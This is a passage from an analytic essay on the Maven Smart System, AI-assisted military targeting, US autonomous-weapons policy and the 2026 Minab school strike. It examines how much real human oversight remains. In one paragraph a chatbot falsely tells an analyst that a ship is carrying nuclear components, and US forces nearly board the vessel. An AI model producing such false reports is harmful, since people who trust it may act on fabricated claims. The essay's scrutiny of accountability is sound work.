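He did not say what kinds of reports these were. They were most likely short written findings about what a model had detected in an image. At the 2024 breakfast he said that computer vision makes detections and "then sometimes renders automatic findings and text", and NGA's announcement of AGAIM that week listed "auto reporting" among its analysts' advances. Longer assessments still took people a lot of time. Asked about Gaza, Whitworth told the reporters that computer vision and better record-keeping had cut the work on one product from about 600 hours of staff time to 200. Markham said in 2026 that automated tools did about 30 percent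 of basic analytic work, but that figure covers tasks such as spotting changes between images and does not measure the share of reports that go out unchecked.

It is also unknown whether any of these reports are used in targeting. They could be, since combatant commanders receive them and also direct strikes, but Whitworth gave no example. Breaking Defense reported in May 2026 that Bredenkamp had since promised that humans would "remain in the loop on decisions that matter the most". She did not say which decisions those were, or whether they included releasing a report.

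The label may be missing from the machine output that targeting staff use most. Whitworth described the label as a border around finished intelligence products, but detections reach the Maven Smart System as a data feed. He did not say whether the feed includes the label or the model's accreditation.

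## The claim that Maven aids decisions and does not make them

Whitworth answered worries about AI in targeting by saying that a commander decides what to strike and the software only helps. He said this most plainly at the Council on Foreign Relations in November 2024, when an audience member asked whether he held decisions involving AI to a different standard from human ones. "Accountability is still with a commander," he replied. He called Maven, including the Maven Smart System (MSS), "a decision-making aid" and "not a decision-maker".

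He was less sure whether targeting would eventually become autonomous, and said "Don't know." He thought autonomy was certainly not the American way of war in offensive operations but probably was in defensive ones, and he deferred to his superiors on the point. He didn't explain the difference, but the usual reason is time. A ship's crew may have only seconds to shoot down an incoming missile, which has nobody on board, whereas an attacking force can usually wait for a second look. The difference is less clear for some of the targets that Maven's users most want to find. A commander who destroys a mobile launcher just before it fires is both attacking and defending, and may have very little time.

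Whitworth also based his assurance on his orders, saying that letting machines make the decisions was "certainly not what I've been instructed to do". He was describing the policy he worked under in 2024, which his superiors could change.

### Human judgment and Directive 3000.09

"Human judgment" can mean several things in targeting. In the earlier hypothetical of a launcher parked beside a runway, a commander can approve the strike, and an analyst can check whether the object is a launcher. Before the operation, a headquarters can set rules, such as a minimum distance from the nearest house. Afterwards, an investigator can hold somebody responsible for the result. A military can do some of these things and skip others. For example, a commander could approve and be held responsible for every strike on a list of 200 targets that nobody has rechecked for years.

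Whitworth promised that people would approve strikes and bear responsibility for them, but he was less clear about who checks the identification. In his May 2025 keynote, he described positive identification as the prerogative of the president, the secretary of defense and the engagement authorities to whom they delegate it. But he had told the Council audience that NGA makes more positive identification calls than almost any other US agency. Both statements can be true, and together they mean that a commander often decides by accepting an identification that somebody else has made, along with that person's stated confidence in it.

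The Pentagon's written policy is looser than Whitworth's assurance. Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", without specifying what level is appropriate. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, and it allows such weapons, in most cases after a review by senior officials. With a weapon of that kind, human judgment may consist only of setting the rules and switching it on. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* noted that the 2012 version also did not ban autonomous weapons or require a "human in the loop", and that the phrase appeared nowhere in Pentagon policy.

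The directive also fits MSS badly, because MSS is not a weapon. If an officer picks a target from the software's list and orders a missile fired at its coordinates, the missile is not autonomous, however the target got on the list. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* discusses treating the whole kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system, which would require a new definition. The Department of Defense already wants the controls of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to show operators clearly which actions they must perform and which the system will perform. That rule would be useful for MSS straight away. Confusion about which actions were left to the operator seems to have contributed to the worst strike of the Iran war.

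On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the secretary of defense to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it annually thereafter. While the update was pending, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argued for tighter definitions because people routinely confuse terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised". The 2023 text was in force when the United States attacked Iran in February.

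Anthropic's language model Claude powered the text features of MSS, and the company's terms barred its use in fully autonomous lethal weapons. According to CSIS, the Pentagon demanded in a renegotiation that Anthropic drop this restriction, and another on mass domestic surveillance, and allow "any lawful use". Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon labelled it a supply chain risk. The dispute shows that the Pentagon's leaders wanted to keep the option of autonomous weapons open, though not that anyone used MSS to strike without human approval. Whitworth's statement is therefore a weak guide to later policy.

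### Whether people have time to judge

A commander's approval protects civilians only if the commander is free to refuse, has enough time and information to judge, and can be held accountable. MSS lets a user refuse at any step between the detection and the strike.

Time is the harder requirement to meet. In the same keynote, Whitworth said Army leaders wanted units to make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour, "choosing and dismissing targets on the battlefield". That is one decision every 3.6 seconds for the unit. The 18th Airborne Corps' targeting cell had 20 people. If that many people each work on separate decisions, each person has 72 seconds per decision. If they work in pairs so that a second person can check the first, each pair has 36 seconds.

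Defenders of the goal have a good reply: many of the decisions are dismissals. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 cases are obvious false alarms that take 20 seconds each. They use five of the cell's 20 working hours, leaving 15 hours for the 100 difficult cases, or nine minutes of one person's time for each. But if one engagement authority must approve all 100 strikes, that person still has only 36 seconds for each. The commander, whom Whitworth holds accountable, may well have too little time to judge even if the staff have enough.

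The other part of the reply is that software saves time people used to waste gathering data. Drew Cukor, Maven's founding director, recalled in an interview quoted by CSIS that staff once spent about 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. On those figures, a 100-minute task included three minutes of analysis. If staff now finish it ten times as fast, in ten minutes, and the software does nearly all the gathering, they can spend about three times as long on analysis as before. This is the best argument for CSIS's claim that MSS can speed up targeting without sacrificing the quality of judgment.

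It works only up to a point. CSIS also cites an unnamed NGA official, from Katrina Manson's book, who said that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of the tenfold gain from computer vision. If the two gains multiply, the 100-minute task now takes two minutes, which is less than the analysis alone used to take. Cukor was recalling his percentages, not measuring them, so the exact point at which greater speed leaves less time for judgment is unknown. But there must be such a point, and neither Whitworth nor the Army leaders he cited said where they thought it was.

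### What the software leaves for people to decide

The software also affects what information a commander sees. According to CSIS, MSS ranks the options for a strike. Sean Batir, the former chief technology officer of NGA's Maven Office, told Manson that language models can help analysts interpret an adversary's intent and develop courses of action. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon relied on MSS in the Iran war to identify the top-priority targets and to help choose the weapons. A person still approves each strike, but may never look at the targets and options that the software ranked low.

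All of this can fairly be called aid, since a good human staff also ranks options for a commander. But a commander can ask a staff officer why a target came first and when somebody last looked at it, and can learn over the years which officers to trust. With software, the commander needs to know in advance what it checks and what it accepts without checking.

Analysts clearly beat Maven in the accuracy tests described earlier, and Air Force Times reports that Maven's rate of correct identifications fell below 30 percent in conditions such as bad weather. Human checking can therefore improve on Maven's results, but not if the checker simply accepts its label. Whitworth set a demanding standard when he told The Cipher Brief that positive identification was "a no-fail mission".

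Service members sometimes accept AI output without checking it enough. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) mentions, alongside the Iran war, an episode in which a special operations analyst used a chatbot that falsely reported that a Chinese-flagged ship was carrying nuclear weapon components to Iran. The analyst had full authority to doubt the report but did not doubt it enough, and American forces nearly boarded the ship. The chatbot was not Maven, and one episode can't show how common such errors are.

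### The war with Iran

The United States and Israel began their war on Iran on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American forces, with the help of MSS, struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and a total of 13,000 after a month. CSIS puts the first day's figure at ten times what was possible before MSS.

A thousand strikes in a day is one every 86 seconds, far slower than the Army's goal for a single unit. People also made many of the decisions beforehand. Senator Kaine's *Letter to SecDef on Minab strikes* (2026) refers to "preselected lists of targets", so the interval between strikes does not measure how long anyone spent judging a target. In principle, planners had years to check the list.

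The first day's targets included the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Iranian officials have said that at least 175 people died. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* estimates that between 170 and 264 students were there when the missiles struck, most of them girls aged seven to twelve.

The school stood on the same block as a Revolutionary Guard naval base and had once been part of it. The New York Times (2026) found that a fence had separated the building from the base between 2013 and 2016. Later satellite images showed public entrances, a sports field painted on the asphalt, and blue and pink walls. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which helps develop targets, still had the building coded as military when it passed the data to Central Command. Officers there used the data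 to create the coordinates for the strike.

People had several chances to catch the mistake. The fullest account comes from officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review, who spoke to Bloomberg and whose statements Torpey summarises:

- An analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that had no link to the main targeting database.
- Some Central Command staff expected MSS to flag stale records or contradictions in the intelligence. It is not clear why they thought it would.
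- MSS took in the site along with other candidates and returned it as a recommended target for the first day. Work on the target list that had once taken hours now took minutes.
- The Pentagon had cut its civilian harm teams by roughly 90 percent. Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody from any of the teams reviewed the site before the launch.

One person reviewing 1,000 targets in 24 hours without a break would have had 86 seconds for each, which is too short for a serious review whatever software they used.

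Sources told CNN, in a report carried by KEYT, that senior commanders bypassed warnings in critical databases that intelligence on possible targets was badly out of date, and approved strikes, including the one that hit the school. Two of the sources gave the reason as "expediency". If that is right, some of the people who could have refused the strikes had been warned that the intelligence was outdated.

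### Whether AI was to blame

Most early accounts did not blame the technology. In March, officials told The New York Times that the error was probably an ordinary human one, not the result of new technology. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reported that analysts had missed subtle changes in the imagery and public information about the school, and argued that AI would have been unlikely to make that mistake. The school had its own website and appeared on Google Maps. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reported that some targeting experts therefore want more automation, such as a cross-check of target lists against public maps that flags anomalies for a person to review.

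Military planners made much the same error in 1999, long before Maven, when they assumed that the CIA had verified a target in Belgrade. The CIA, using old maps, had mistaken the Chinese embassy for a Yugoslav arms agency, and American aircraft bombed it.

Bloomberg's later account does not really contradict the early ones. The building's false label came from a human-made database, and MSS may have worked as its engineers intended, but some officers mistakenly counted on it to catch bad data. Palantir regarded that as the government's job. A company spokesperson told Bloomberg that Palantir is not responsible for the data fed into MSS or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and denied that there was any evidence against its software.

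Palantir has since added features that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, and a person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the features had already caught some anomalies. This is an improvement, but it could also encourage users to leave even more of the checking to MSS. "Decision-making aid" was an accurate description of MSS at Minab, but it did not make clear which parts of the decision were still the users' responsibility.

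Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often came from false assumptions nobody challenged, and that AI can speed up such errors. Lewis thinks checking the results afterwards matters more than whether a human or a machine decides. He added that militaries rarely ask for AI features that prevent civilian harm and so don't get them. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, was more concerned that operators have very little time to review the intelligence on a target. Minab partly supports both views, but it supports Lewis's more. The label had been wrong for about a decade, and a few extra minutes on the first day would have helped only if somebody had used them to look at a recent image.

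*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found no evidence that AI reduced civilian harm in Somalia. Harm rose when the US military introduced AI to its targeting there, but this does not prove that AI caused the rise, since commanders may have changed much else about the campaign. The investigation concerns Maven's early experiments, well before NGA took over.

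### NGA's connection to the strike

Whitworth had left NGA almost four months before the strike, and Bredenkamp was director. The New York Times reported in March that investigators were examining the work of NGA, the DIA and Central Command. When the DIA's data on a target is old, intelligence officers are expected to verify it with NGA's imagery or data, so NGA's work is close to the step that failed.

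It does not show that NGA made the mistake. NGA may have had a recent image that nobody asked for, or its own analysts may have missed the change. Torpey's summary lists outdated satellite imagery among the causes but does not name NGA as its source. None of these accounts traces the strike to a detection by an NGA computer-vision model, so accrediting the models more strictly would probably not have prevented it. A model trained to find playgrounds might have given someone reason to doubt the target, if NGA had one and somebody had run it on the site.

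NGA was also connected through the software, because it still administered MSS on 28 February, nine days before Feinberg's order to move the system. As administrator, NGA was one of the bodies that could have made sure users knew MSS did not check the age of its data, but it is not publicly known whether it tried.

### Who has answered for it

Whitworth's claim also depends on somebody being held to account, and little about this is public. The Pentagon gave the inquiry to a general from outside Central Command. According to Egypt Independent, lawmakers have said that the general submitted a first version in April and that Central Command has held it since. More than 120 House Democrats asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in March what part Maven had played, and by late September he had not answered publicly. O'Connor reported on 26 November that the Pentagon had still not released the inquiry's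 findings.

In September the United Nations fact-finding mission on Iran found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. It concluded that the American failure to verify the target "went beyond mere negligence". The Pentagon declined to comment. President Trump first blamed Iran and later said he doubted anyone would ever be able to say what happened.

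Nine months after the strike, the Pentagon had not publicly identified the commander who approved it or explained what that person knew about the age of the intelligence. The military may have disciplined people internally without announcing it, and it can have good reasons to finish an inquiry before naming anyone.
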